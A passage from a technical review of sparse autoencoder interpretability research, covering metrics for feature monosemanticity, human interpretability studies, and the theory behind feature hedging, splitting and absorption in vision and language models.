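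Filus and Pokuciński, who designed the overlap score, also removed the features most useful for recognising a class of images and recorded how much accuracy fell. When they removed four features, an SAE's average overlap score predicted the fall better than its MonoSemanticity score did for CLIP (a correlation of 0.86 against 0.65), but slightly worse for DINOv3 and BLIP2. The overlap score therefore seems more robust to anisotropy but not better in general. It may also miss the mixing of object and background that is common in images. For example, a feature that fired on both tennis balls and tennis courts would score well, because those images share many other features.

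One remedy is to keep the original score and report it alongside the score expected by chance. *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which applies the score to models of satellite data, recommends two baselines: the score of a feature that fires equally everywhere, and the scores from an SAE whose decoder directions stay random. Trained SAEs always scored higher than those with random directions, but the random directions achieved much of the trained score. *Lost or Hidden?* (2026) reports a larger advantage over a baseline that shuffles the image embeddings. That baseline is easier to beat, because after shuffling, a feature's score reflects only the similarity of randomly chosen images.

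### Comparing images with text

Liao and colleagues computed the score for both images and text in Qwen2.5-VL. At layer 15, features that responded to both averaged 0.492 for images and 0.869 for text. They took this as a sign that monosemantic concepts are inherently harder for SAEs to learn from images than from text.

The two numbers don't support that conclusion without baselines. Both use SigLIP 2, which encodes images and text, but sharing an encoder does not put them on the same scale. *Beyond Cross-Modal Alignment* (Yan, Cui and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier findings that such encoders often place images and text in separate regions of their embedding space. As a hypothetical example, if two random image fragments had an average similarity of 0.45 and two random text fragments 0.85, the image score would be 9% above chance and the text score only 2% above, which reverses their order.

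Liao and colleagues chose image examples partly by how well the active patches matched a coherent region, but chose text examples only by activation. All the text came from one-sentence captions written by a single model, so any two pieces of it are probably fairly similar. The scores hardly changed across the four layers they tested, staying between 0.490 and 0.510 for images and between 0.862 and 0.872 for text, as one would expect if the scores mostly reflected the encoder and the choice of examples.

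Yan and colleagues designed two scores to address this problem. The first measures how much more similar a feature's top examples are than random examples, as a percentage. The second is the share of pairs in which the top examples are more similar than random ones, so a feature with random top examples would score about 50%. The second score puts images and text on a common scale, but it ignores the size of the difference, so a feature whose top examples are only slightly more similar than random ones in every pair scores 100%. Comparing scores across modalities can therefore show which features beat chance more often, but not which modality has more polysemantic features.

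It is safer to compare two SAEs on the same kind of input with the same encoder, as *Same Concept, Different Directions* (2026) does by plotting image and text scores separately. Liao and colleagues also did this to test their own structured SAE. They grouped neighbouring patches that attend to one another into regions, then added one term to the training loss that discourages a feature from firing in several regions and another that encourages patches in the same region to use the same few features.

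At layer 15, the structured SAE raised the average overlap between a feature's active patches and its best-matching region from 0.516 to 0.594. This increase was expected because the test used the same kind of regions as the training loss. The image score rose from 0.492 to 0.518 for features that responded to both modalities. But the share of features that responded only to images grew from 27% to 58%, and their score fell from 0.479 to 0.441. The average score across all features that responded to images fell slightly, from about 0.49 to 0.47. The structured SAE may mainly have changed which features count as multimodal.

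Liao and colleagues' best evidence of mixing comes from comparing what each multimodal feature responded to in images and in text. A language model summarised both and judged whether the summaries were consistent. At layer 15, they were consistent for only 32% of the ordinary SAE's multimodal features and 35% of the structured SAE's. Some of the mismatches must come from poor summaries, but it would be surprising if most did.

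### Matching features to human annotations

Klotz and colleagues used human labels instead of similarity as measured by an encoder. They trained four types of SAE on CLIP and DINOv2, with 128 to 4,096 features. The labels came from CUB, a dataset of bird photographs with 312 attributes such as bill shape and breast pattern, and COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes with 80 kinds of object.

Klotz and colleagues first looked for the feature whose firing best matched each label, measured by F1. They also matched labels to small groups of features, adding one feature at a time to cover cases the others had missed. A group counted as active if any of its features fired. Groups of up to three consistently matched the labels better than single features. When they allowed up to 20 features for one SAE trained on CUB, half of the attributes used five or fewer and a few used more than ten.

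A match could still be due to correlation, as with the ball and the tennis court, so they also edited the images. An image generator changed one attribute of a bird, for example from a plain breast to a spotted one, or removed one type of object from a scene. After automatic and manual checks, they kept 2,933 pairs of bird images and 2,534 pairs of scenes. The score for a set of pairs is

$$\text{TAPAScore} = \Delta_{\text{add}} - \Delta_{\text{rem}}$$

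where $\Delta_{\text{add}}$ is the average change in whether the features matched to the added attribute are active, and $\Delta_{\text{rem}}$ is the same for the removed attribute. If the "spotted" features switch on in 40% of pairs and the "plain" features switch off in 30%, the score is 0.4 − (−0.3) = 0.7. The maximum is 2 for birds and 1 for scenes, where nothing is added.

Klotz and colleagues then repeated the measurements on an untrained SAE and on random activations. TAPAScore dropped to nearly zero and the matching scores fell clearly, but the MonoSemanticity score barely changed on either dataset. This is probably the most serious evidence against using the MonoSemanticity score to evaluate a whole SAE. Klotz and colleagues averaged it over all features, though they acknowledge that its designers meant it for individual ones. It could still be useful for finding the most coherent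 features in a trained SAE.

Larger dictionaries often matched the labels better but responded worse to the edits. For TopK SAEs, a common type, trained on CLIP's bird vectors, the match improved up to 2,048 features, but TAPAScore peaked early and then dropped sharply. The decline was milder with DINOv2, and Matryoshka SAEs trained on DINOv2's bird vectors improved with size. Klotz and colleagues recommend moderate sizes. All the SAEs matched the labels much worse than classifiers trained directly on the encoder's vectors, so the encoders contain information about these attributes that the features do not isolate.

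The edits also switched some features matched to unchanged attributes on or off, in 12% of cases for scenes and 21% for birds. Klotz and colleagues consider these rates low, but 21% is high for attributes that were meant to stay the same. Faulty edits may explain some of the switching, since the team rejected about 11% of a sample of bird pairs that had passed the automatic check.

As with labelled text, the study can miss a second meaning that the labels don't cover. Written explanations could expose such a meaning. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) adapted automated interpretation to images by captioning each part of a picture and having a language model predict a feature's activation from the captions. The resulting scores did not correlate with the MonoSemanticity score or the other standard measures, nor did those measures correlate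 with one another. Researchers who choose different measures can therefore easily reach different conclusions about the same SAE.

### Human studies of vision units

The most direct test of whether a unit is interpretable is to ask people to predict what activates it. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) showed participants some images that activated a unit strongly and others that activated it weakly, then asked which of two new images would activate it strongly. They tested 80 units in each of nine models and found that larger and more capable models were not necessarily easier to interpret.

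Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, found a flaw in this design. They replaced the strongly activating images with ones from the middle of the range, so participants should have had to guess. Participants were still right 60% of the time for one model and 54% for another, presumably because they could rule out the image that resembled the weak examples. In the original study, the first model scored 83% and the second 80%, but the second was further above its baseline from this test. This undermines the ranking of models more than the general finding about scale.

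Colin and colleagues' study used SAE features from six vision transformers and analysed answers from 377 people. Participants studied a feature's top images, with heatmaps of where it fired, and then either clicked where they thought it would fire in a new image or described it in words. The median clicking score, where 50 is chance, was 86 for a model trained on labelled images and between 71 and 80 for CLIP, SigLIP, DINOv2 and DINOv3. DINOv2 had the lowest score, yet people were most confident when describing its features. Accuracy on standard vision tasks did not predict which models were easier to interpret, though six models are too few to rule out a relationship.

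The models with more localised features scored higher, and Colin and colleagues suggest that features spread over a whole scene give people nothing clear to point to. However, they assume without testing that every SAE feature is monosemantic. A feature that fired on both a ball and the court around it would also be spread out and hard to point to, so remaining polysemantic features could explain some of the difference between models.

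## Why training produces mixed features

Features that mix a hat with a black suit, or a pug with the word "umpire", sometimes result from poor training, but successful training can produce them too. SAE training rewards accurate reconstruction from few active features, and a dictionary of mixed features can do better on both counts than one in which every feature stands for a single concept. In such cases, improving on these two measures makes the features more polysemantic.

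### A mixed dictionary with a lower error

Suppose a layer represents two concepts, A and B, along perpendicular directions of length 1. Both are present on 30% of inputs, A alone on 10%, B alone on 10%, and neither on 50%. An SAE has two features, each with an activation of 0 or 1, and only one can be active at a time. Each concept that the reconstruction leaves out or wrongly adds increases the squared error by 1.

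| Concepts present | Probability | Error with features A and B | Error with features A+B and A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.3 | 1 | 0 |
| A alone | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| B alone | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |
| Neither | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Expected error | | 0.3 | 0.1 |

With one feature per concept, the SAE can reconstruct only one of the two concepts when both are present. Replacing the feature for B with one that adds both concepts lets the SAE reconstruct both. It then makes errors only when B occurs alone, because leaving the A+B feature off omits B and turning it on wrongly adds A. B occurs with A three times as often as it occurs alone, so the expected error falls from 0.3 to 0.1. If activations could take any value, the A+B feature could activate at half strength on B alone, and the expected error would fall to 0.05.

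To measure this kind of mixing, Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, compare each feature's direction with the directions of the true concepts. For a dictionary of $F$ features with directions $d_i$, and concepts with directions $v_\ell$, the polysemanticity is

$$P = \frac{1}{F} \sum_{i=1}^{F} \left(1 - \max_{\ell}\, \cos^2(d_i, v_\ell)\right)$$

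A feature contributes 0 if it points along one concept's direction, and more if it points between several. In the example, the A+B feature is at 45 degrees to both concepts, so its largest squared cosine is 0.5 and it contributes 0.5, while the feature for A contributes 0. The mixed dictionary's polysemanticity is the average of the two, 0.25, compared with 0 for the dictionary with one feature per concept.

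Tests based on inputs could easily miss this mixing. A is present every time the A+B feature fires, so "A" is an accurate label for the inputs that activate it. Only the feature's direction shows that it also represents B. But the measure ignores how closely the mixed concepts are related, so a blend of salt and pepper counts the same as a blend of Socrates and Los Angeles.

### What the theorems establish

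Mencattini and colleagues borrow two terms from data compression theory, which studies how much accuracy one has to give up for a shorter message. They call the average number of active features the rate and the reconstruction error the distortion. They then add polysemanticity as a third quantity and prove several results about how the three constrain one another.

Mencattini and colleagues' most general theorem concerns the smallest rate that any SAE of a given kind can achieve within set limits on error and polysemanticity. Tightening either limit can never reduce this rate, because a stricter limit only removes SAEs from the set of candidates. This reasoning needs no assumptions about the concepts, but it also establishes little. The theorem allows the smallest rate to stay the same when the limit on polysemanticity tightens, so it doesn't show that single-concept features require a higher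 rate. Their remark that monosemanticity is "never a free lunch" is stronger than what they prove.

To put a size on the cost, they make up to four assumptions:

- The concepts' directions are perpendicular.
- The SAE has no offsets, which means no $b_i$ in the encoder and no constant vector $c$ in the decoder.
- In a single-concept dictionary, the encoder and decoder share their weights.
- Each feature's weights are a plain sum of concept directions, with every concept either fully in or fully out.

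The assumption about shared weights costs nothing, since they show that a single-concept dictionary with shared weights can always do at least as well as one without. With perpendicular directions and plain sums, single-concept dictionaries whose features fire only when their concepts are present obey an exact law:

$$D + R = \text{average number of concepts present}$$

where $D$ is the expected error and $R$ is the average number of active features. Each active feature removes exactly one unit of error, so the total cannot change.

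In the example, the average number of concepts present is 2 × 0.3 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.8. The dictionary with features for A and B has an error of 0.3 and an average of 0.5 active features, which add up to 0.8. The mixed dictionary has an error of 0.1 and an average of 0.4 active features if none of its features are active when B appears alone. By the law, a single-concept dictionary needs an average of at least 0.7 active features to match that error. Mencattini and colleagues call this increase in active features a rate tax.

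The four assumptions together make it possible to calculate the error of any dictionary and determine when mixing concepts in one feature lowers it. For example, an SAE might have two features, both of which can be active at once, to represent three concepts. If the features represent the second and third concepts, replacing the feature for the second with one that adds the first and second together lowers the error exactly when the second concept occurs with the first more often than without it.

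These assumptions are far from realistic. Perpendicular directions rule out superposition, which was the reason for using SAEs. Still, the results show that SAEs can mix concepts even when their directions don't overlap. Mencattini and colleagues also trained SAEs on 20 artificial concepts in six dimensions, where the directions had to overlap. Penalising polysemanticity during training again led to higher error or more active features.

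They conclude that polysemanticity is a problem with the data, and that reducing it without raising the rate or the error requires a different training distribution. This may be right if both must stay fixed, but researchers can choose a higher rate. If the SAE in the example can activate two features at once, the dictionary with separate features for A and B has no error, while the mixed dictionary still has error whenever B occurs alone.

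### Testing existing metrics against the tradeoff

Nobody knows the true concept directions in a real model, so researchers use substitute measures of feature quality. Mencattini and colleagues used their theory to test nine measures from SAEBench, a standard set of SAE benchmarks. They reasoned that an SAE with fewer active features and lower error than another meets tighter limits, so it should be at least as polysemantic. A good measure should therefore not show it as less polysemantic.

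They applied this test to published scores for TopK and ReLU SAEs trained on Gemma. The table shows five of the nine measures. "Wrong order" is the share of pairs that the measure ranked opposite to the prediction (50% by chance). The correlation between the measure and the predicted order would be close to 1 for a good measure.

| Measure | Wrong order, TopK | Correlation, TopK | Wrong order, ReLU | Correlation, ReLU |
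|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated interpretation | 89% | −0.68 | 99% | −0.63 |
| Unlearning (removing knowledge through features) | 76% | −0.54 | 79% | −0.43 |
| Feature absorption | 48% | +0.18 | 77% | −0.23 |
| Feature splitting | 44% | +0.21 | 41% | −0.11 |
| Sparse probing (detecting concepts from a few features) | 35% | +0.19 | 71% | −0.30 |

No measure clearly passed. Automated interpretation, the most expensive measure, did worst. It almost always gave the better score to the SAE with fewer active features and lower error.

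This evidence against the measures is weaker than it seems, because the theorem is about the least polysemantic SAE that could exist within each set of limits, while the test compares SAEs that researchers actually trained. A wider dictionary usually has a lower error at the same L0, and there is good evidence, described below, that it also mixes correlated concepts less. If the comparison included SAEs of different widths, even a perfect measure of polysemanticity would rank many pairs in the order the test counts as wrong. The results for automated interpretation could mean that it fails to detect mixing, or that the SAEs it scored higher really were less mixed.

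### Too few features for the concepts

In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) studied what happens when a dictionary has fewer features than there are concepts. In their simplest experiment, they trained an SAE with a single feature on two concepts with perpendicular directions. Ideally, the feature would represent only concept 1, but whether it did depended on how the two concepts occurred together.

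A short calculation explains why. Suppose the feature fires exactly when concept 1 is present. The constant vector $c$ can cover the average activation vector when the feature is silent, so the best direction for the feature is the difference between the average vectors with and without concept 1:

$$d = v_1 + \big[P(2 \mid 1) - P(2 \mid \text{not } 1)\big]\, v_2$$

Here $P(2 \mid 1)$ is the probability that concept 2 is present when concept 1 is. The formula correctly predicts the sign of the mixing in all four cases that Chanin and colleagues tested.

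| Relation between the concepts | $P(2 \mid 1)$ | $P(2 \mid \text{not } 1)$ | Predicted share of concept 2 | What the feature learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | Concept 1 only |
| Concept 2 occurs only with concept 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | Concept 1 plus some of concept 2 |
| Positively correlated | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | Concept 1 plus some of concept 2, if the sparsity penalty was low |
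| Negatively correlated | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.1 | Concept 1 minus some of concept 2 |

Chanin and colleagues call this feature hedging. A stronger sparsity penalty prevented it only for positively correlated concepts, where mixing makes the feature fire on some extra inputs. In the other two cases, mixing doesn't make the feature fire more often, so the penalty has no effect. Giving the SAE a second feature solved the problem for both kinds of correlated concepts.

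Mencattini and colleagues disagree with this account. They argue that mixing depends on how often concepts occur together, not on whether they are correlated, and construct a case where uncorrelated concepts mix. The disagreement probably comes from their assumption that the SAE has no offsets. Without a constant vector, the best feature for concept 1 includes 0.2 of concept 2 even when the two are independent, because 0.2 is the average amount of concept 2 present. A constant vector can supply this amount instead, and in the experiment it did. SAEs normally have one, so correlation is likely to be the better guide to mixing in practice.

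Hedging is harder to measure in a real model because the concepts are unknown. Chanin and colleagues trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, added 64 new features to each and continued training. If an old feature had been covering part of a concept that now had its own feature, its decoder direction should lose that part. They measured how far the old directions moved along the new ones, subtracted the movement along random directions, and compared the result with the same measurement for an SAE trained equally long without new features.

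Hedging was much greater in SAEs with 4,096 features or fewer, but some remained even at 65,536, the largest width tested. In one case, a single feature added to an SAE came to fire on links to CSS style sheets in web pages. The old feature that lost the most in the new feature's direction responded to "rel", an HTML attribute that web pages use mainly for such links. The theory predicts that general and specific features like these will mix. The small effect at large widths is less certain because it was measured against random directions, which are a lenient baseline. New features are likely to point in directions where activations vary a lot, and old features may drift in those directions anyway.

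Chanin and colleagues think hedging affects nearly all SAEs trained on language models, because even very wide ones seem to miss concepts and most concepts are correlated with others. Widening the dictionary reduces hedging but worsens feature absorption. Matryoshka SAEs limit absorption but hedge more, because their inner groups of features have to reconstruct the input alone, like a narrow SAE. Giving those groups less weight in the loss improved results on several benchmarks, but Chanin and colleagues don't expect a single weighting to remove both problems.

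### Too few active features

A dictionary with enough features can still mix concepts if too few of them can be active at once. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, generated data from 50 correlated concepts, of which 11 were present on average. With an L0 (the average number of active features) of 11, the SAE recovered the concepts exactly. With an L0 of 18, it mixed some concepts but still learned many correct features. With an L0 of 5, every feature was mixed, most severely those for common concepts.

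The trained SAE, with its mixed features, reconstructed its inputs more accurately than an SAE that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built from the true concepts. At an L0 of 5, their mean squared errors were 2.73 and 4.88, respectively. Researchers often judge SAE designs by plotting error against L0, and the SAE built from the true concepts would look worse on such a plot.

Training also moved an SAE away from the correct dictionary. In a smaller experiment with five concepts, two of which were present on average, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso started the SAE at the correct dictionary and set L0 to 1.8. One concept was positively correlated with the other four, and the features for those four each picked up some of its direction. When the correlation was negative, they picked up a negative amount, and when there was no correlation, they didn't mix. Negative mixing could be very common in language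 models, because most pairs of topics rarely occur together. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the example of a French poetry feature that contains a negative amount of the Harry Potter direction.

They also prove that the correct dictionary is not even a local minimum of the error when some inputs contain more concepts than the SAE can have active features. The proof covers TopK SAEs with perpendicular concepts, shared encoder and decoder weights, and no offsets. If a feature fires while another concept is present but has no active feature, tilting the active feature slightly towards the missing concept recovers some of it. The gain is proportional to the tilt, while the harm on other inputs is proportional to the tilt squared, so a small enough tilt always lowers the error. Like Mencattini and colleagues' results, this proof predicts mixing even for independent concepts, but the experiment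 did not find such mixing. The experiment's SAEs could use a constant vector, which may again explain the difference.

An L0 that is too low early in training can do lasting damage to the features. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso gradually raised L0 from 2 to the correct value of 11, many features stayed wrong. Lowering it from 20 to 11 worked well.

The correct L0 is unknown for real models, so the researchers looked for a sign of mixing that doesn't require knowing the true concepts. If many features contain part of the same concept, their decoder directions should be more similar. In the artificial data, average similarity between decoder directions was lowest at the correct L0. The researchers then trained SAEs with 32,768 features on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. In both models, similarity rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. The SAEs were also best at detecting labelled concepts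 from a few features at roughly that L0. Most publicly available SAEs they checked had an L0 below 100.

If this is right, many published results about SAE features come from dictionaries that were too sparse. It would also help explain why Zhang and Wang found that the most dominant features were harder to explain mainly in the sparser SAE designs. But the evidence for an L0 of 200 is not conclusive. For one layer of Gemma, the similarity curve was nearly flat over a wide range of higher values. At an L0 of 750, some features seemed to become cleaner and others more mixed, which suggests that no single value suits every feature. The best value also depends on the width of the dictionary. Fereidouni and colleagues' separability scores instead favour an L0 of about 100 over higher values, though rarely active features can inflate these scores.

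### Proofs that SAEs can recover the true concepts

Two theoretical papers from 2025 give conditions under which an SAE finds the true concepts. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) analyses SAEs with no offsets or sparsity penalty and at least as many features as concepts. It proves that the best SAE recovers every concept exactly if concepts are so rare that almost no input contains more than one, and if no two concept directions point partly the same way. If the numbers of features and concepts are equal, this solution is unique apart from the order of the features.

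When several concepts are present, some activations shrink or vanish, as in the triangle of three concepts described earlier. This failure differs from mixing because the features still point in the correct directions. Cui and colleagues suggest reducing the problem by giving the more polysemantic entries of the activation vector less weight in the loss, and report that this made features more monosemantic in experiments.

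*Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (Chen, Sheen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a particular SAE training method finds every concept under certain conditions. The method keeps features sparse by repeatedly adjusting each feature's offset $b_i$, which controls how often the feature fires, instead of penalizing activations. The proof assumes that each activation vector is a sum of a few concept directions with non-negative strengths, and it allows more concepts than dimensions. It also requires further conditions, including an SAE wide enough to start with features in suitable positions.

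Chen and colleagues also trained an improved version of the method on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model. It matched the best trade-off between error and sparsity, and its features were more consistent between training runs than those of TopK SAEs. This consistency is only indirect evidence that the method recovers the underlying features, because a method could also find the same mixtures in every run.

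### Which conditions hold in real models

Cui and colleagues' condition of extreme sparsity almost certainly does not hold. If Chanin and Garriga-Alonso are even roughly right about L0, a single token in a small language model involves around 200 concepts rather than one. Chen and colleagues' assumption of a few non-negative concepts per input is more plausible, though some concepts may not fit a sum of single directions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso cite evidence that models represent certain concepts as circles.

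Real concepts also differ greatly in frequency, and this alone can prevent an SAE from recovering them. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated data from 3,200 independent concepts in 100 dimensions, with 20 present on average. They gave each SAE the correct width and L0, so the causes of mixing described above should not have applied.

| SAE design | Concepts recovered, all equally common | Concepts recovered, a few common and most rare |
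|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka | Almost none | 7–9% |

When some concepts were more common than others, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance in the activations, but they recovered almost only the most common concepts. The setting was unusually hard in that its concepts interfered with one another much more than random directions would in a real model. Two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.1 in 100 dimensions, compared with about 0.02 in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B.

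Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, got better results from data that they designed to be more realistic. The data has 16,384 concepts in 768 dimensions, with correlations, unequal frequencies and hierarchies, in which some concepts occur only when a more general one does. They trained SAEs with 4,096 features because, they argue, real SAEs always have fewer features than the model has concepts. The best design, Matryoshka, had an average F1 score of about 0.88 when they used each feature to detect its closest concept. Classifiers trained on the true labels scored 0.97 on the 4,096 most common concepts, so the SAEs failed to fully isolate concepts that were easy to read from the activations.

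The proofs require an SAE to have at least one feature per concept. Whether real SAEs always have too few depends on how finely we divide concepts. At any fine level of detail they probably do, because even very wide SAEs seem to miss some concepts.

The encoder may be another obstacle. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that the usual recovery guarantees apply to methods that search for the best sparse combination of features for each input. An SAE's encoder makes only one nearly linear calculation, which may not be enough to find that combination. The guarantees also require that no two concept directions be too similar, and it is unclear whether the dictionaries SAEs learn meet this condition. But a more powerful encoder isn't necessarily better. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's benchmark included matching pursuit, which chooses features one at a time and subtracts each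 one's contribution before choosing the next. It had the lowest reconstruction error of any design but recovered concepts poorly, apparently because it used accidental overlaps between directions to improve the reconstruction.

Theorems about the best possible SAE may not describe the SAEs that training produces. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, trained 200 SAEs on 256 known concepts in 64 dimensions, some of which occurred only when another concept did. Theory predicts that such pairs will merge into one feature, at least in the simplest case with two concepts. None of the SAEs merged a pair, but none recovered all the concepts either. They reconstructed the activations almost perfectly using features that were typically not close to any concept. The median concept's best-matching feature had a cosine similarity to it of only 0.47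 to 0.73, depending on the settings. Doubling the training time for one group of SAEs made almost no difference, and neither did a more standard training procedure.

These SAEs were hardly sparse, which limits what the result implies for other designs. About 75 to 120 features were active on a typical input, more than the 64 dimensions of the activation vector, so training for accurate reconstruction did little to make the features match concepts. Plascencia used the original ReLU design, which only penalises activations. In Korznikov and colleagues' tests, only TopK SAEs, which cap the number of active features on every input, ever recovered nearly all the concepts. How an SAE enforces sparsity may therefore matter as much as whether the concepts are recoverable in theory.

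## Features that split, overlap or change between training runs

A feature can meet the working definition of monosemanticity and still be a poor unit for explaining a model. The inputs that activate it may all fit one concept, but it may not activate on other examples of that concept, or it may exist only because of chance details of one training run. Tests based on activating inputs tend to miss these faults because they start from inputs that already activate the feature.

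### Feature splitting

Wider dictionaries often replace a broad feature with several narrower ones, a pattern researchers call feature splitting. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) reports a simple case in an SAE with about 16,000 features trained on Gemma-2-2B. One feature fired on tokens beginning with a capital L and another on tokens beginning with a lower-case l, but no single feature covered both.

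To detect splits like this, they trained a classifier on the feature that best predicted a letter, then on the best two, and so on. They counted a split whenever one more feature raised the F1 score by more than 0.03. For the letter L, the second feature added about 0.08 and each later one added less than 0.01. By this measure, sparser SAEs split letters into more features.

Splitting does little harm if people can tell which features belong together. It matters more when the model uses the broad concept. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a dictionary with separate features for commas, full stops and question marks but none for punctuation. Each narrow feature's decoder direction still includes the punctuation direction, but nobody would find it by looking for a feature that fires on all punctuation.

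Splitting also can't separate every narrow concept from the broader one that contains it. Zhang and colleagues prove that a group of ReLU features firing together can pick out only a convex region of activation space, one that contains the straight line between any two of its points. If the activation vectors for a narrow concept surround some that belong only to the broader concept, any group that fires on all the narrow concept's vectors must also fire on the ones they surround.

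### Feature absorption and the first-letter task

Absorption is harder to notice because the general feature remains but doesn't activate in certain cases where a more specific feature activates instead. Chanin and colleagues studied this with the task of identifying a token's first letter, where the right answer is known for every input. They gave Gemma-2-2B a few words paired with their first letters, followed by a new word, and recorded the residual stream at the new word. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to predict the first letter from these activations. For each letter, they selected the SAE feature whose encoder weights were most similar to the probe.

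None of the SAEs matched the probe's accuracy. In very sparse SAEs, the letter features rarely fired on the wrong words but missed many of the right ones. In less sparse SAEs, they missed fewer words but fired on more wrong ones.

The main example is feature 6510 in an SAE on layer 3 of the model (counting from 0), a feature for tokens beginning with S. Its F1 score was 0.81, and it fired on most words beginning with S, but not on "short". Feature 1085 fired on "short" and its variants. Its decoder direction had a cosine of only 0.12 with the "starts with S" probe, about a fifth of feature 6510's. But it fired about five times as strongly, so it added a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction.

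Setting feature 1085, the feature for "short", to zero greatly reduced the model's preference for S over other letters, while setting any other feature to zero had little effect. After Chanin and colleagues removed the probe's direction from feature 1085, setting it to zero made little difference. This is good evidence that the model was getting the information that "short" begins with S from this feature.

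Both features look monosemantic from the inputs that activate them. Feature 6510 fires on words beginning with S, and feature 1085 fires on "short". The only signs of a problem are feature 6510's failure to fire on "short" and feature 1085's direction. Someone who relied on feature 6510 to detect words beginning with S would have no warning that it misses "short", and a feature meant to detect deception could fail in the same way.

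To measure how common this is, Chanin and colleagues looked for tokens that the probe classified correctly but that activated none of the SAE's features for that letter. They counted a token as absorbed if one other feature pointed at least slightly in the probe's direction and affected the model's answer far more than any other feature did. The absorption rate is the number of absorbed tokens divided by the number that the probe classified correctly.

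They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of publicly available ones. The rate rose with width and sparsity, and varied widely between letters. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) report low rates for SAEs that are barely sparse. One ReLU SAE with about 1,300 active features per token had a rate of 5.3%. Training on a tenth of the data gave 2.1%, and training on a hundredth gave 4.1%, so more data did not steadily reduce absorption.

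These rates probably understate the problem. The measure misses cases where two features share the absorption or where the general feature still fires weakly. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because by then the model has moved the first-letter information to the position where it will answer.

A bigger limitation is that most measurements come from this one spelling task. *Tree SAE* (2026), which proposes a dictionary with a built-in hierarchy, still uses it. In a small model trained on children's stories, however, Bussmann and colleagues found a case unrelated to spelling. An SAE with 300 features had one that fired on "she", "girl" and female names. In an SAE with 1,000 features, the corresponding feature no longer fired on "Lily", which had its own feature.

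### Why sparsity rewards absorption

Training favours this arrangement because fewer features fire. If 25% of tokens begin with S and a fifth of these are "short", then without absorption the S feature and the "short" feature both fire on "short", and the two together average 0.30 activations per token. With absorption, only the "short" feature, whose decoder direction includes the direction for S, fires on "short", and the average falls to 0.25.

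| Token | Share of tokens | Active features without absorption | Active features with absorption |
|---|---|---|---|
| "short" | 5% | 2 | 1 |
| Another word beginning with S | 20% | 1 | 1 |
| Anything else | 75% | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | 0.30 | 0.25 |

The dictionaries with and without absorption both reconstruct every token perfectly, so their losses differ only in the sparsity penalty. If $p_{11}$ is the share of tokens with both concepts and $p_{10}$ the share with only the general one, absorption reduces the average penalty from $2p_{11} + p_{10}$ to $p_{11} + p_{10}$. Chanin and colleagues also prove that the penalty falls steadily as absorption increases from none to complete, so training can reach complete absorption without the penalty rising along the way.

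Their proof uses a penalty that ignores the length of decoder directions. Absorption also lowers the penalty that Templeton and colleagues used, which takes length into account. The direction for "short" is then the sum of two perpendicular directions of length 1, so its length is √2. The penalty on "short" falls from 2λ to about 1.41λ, instead of to λ.

Absorption, unlike feature hedging, persists even when each concept has its own feature. In Chanin and colleagues' toy experiment, an SAE with four features recovered four independent concepts perfectly. When one concept could occur only with another, the SAE showed absorption for that pair but still recovered the other two. Absorption also occurs in SAEs that cap the number of active features, because it leaves room under the cap for another feature.

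The proof assumes that a concept has the same strength whenever it is present. When Chanin and colleagues let the strength of the general concept vary, absorption became partial. With both concepts at strength 1, the general feature fired at 0.22, and when the general concept dropped to 0.75, the feature stopped firing. Partial absorption also appeared when the specific concept occurred without the general one 5% of the time. Absorption does not require a strict hierarchy, although a strict hierarchy makes it stronger.

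### Features that combine other features

Sparsity can also favour combining independent concepts. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six features, one for each colour and each shape, uses two of them to describe a blue square. A dictionary with nine features, one for each combination, uses a single feature and is therefore sparser, but it has no separate feature for blue.

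Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, asked whether any SAE width gives a canonical set of features, meaning one that is unique, complete and impossible to break down further. They studied SAEs with 768 to 98,304 features trained on GPT-2 Small.

Researchers added features from a wider sparse autoencoder (SAE) to a narrower one, one at a time. If the reconstruction improved, the feature contained information that the narrower SAE lacked. If it got worse, the narrower SAE already represented much of the same information, which was now counted twice. Features tended to improve the reconstruction if their decoder directions had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every decoder direction in the narrower SAE. Of the 1,536 features in one SAE, 657 had no close counterpart in a 768-feature SAE, including one for the phrase "make sure".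 Many of the others were finer versions of existing features, and some resembled several existing features at once, as a "blue square" feature would resemble separate features for "blue" and "square".

They then trained a second SAE, which they call a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of a first SAE with 49,152 features. The meta-SAE had 2,304 features and used about four to reconstruct each direction. The direction for Albert Einstein broke into parts for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words beginning with E. These parts were similar to the features of an ordinary SAE with 3,072 features, which suggests that the larger SAE's features were partly combinations of features found in smaller SAEs.

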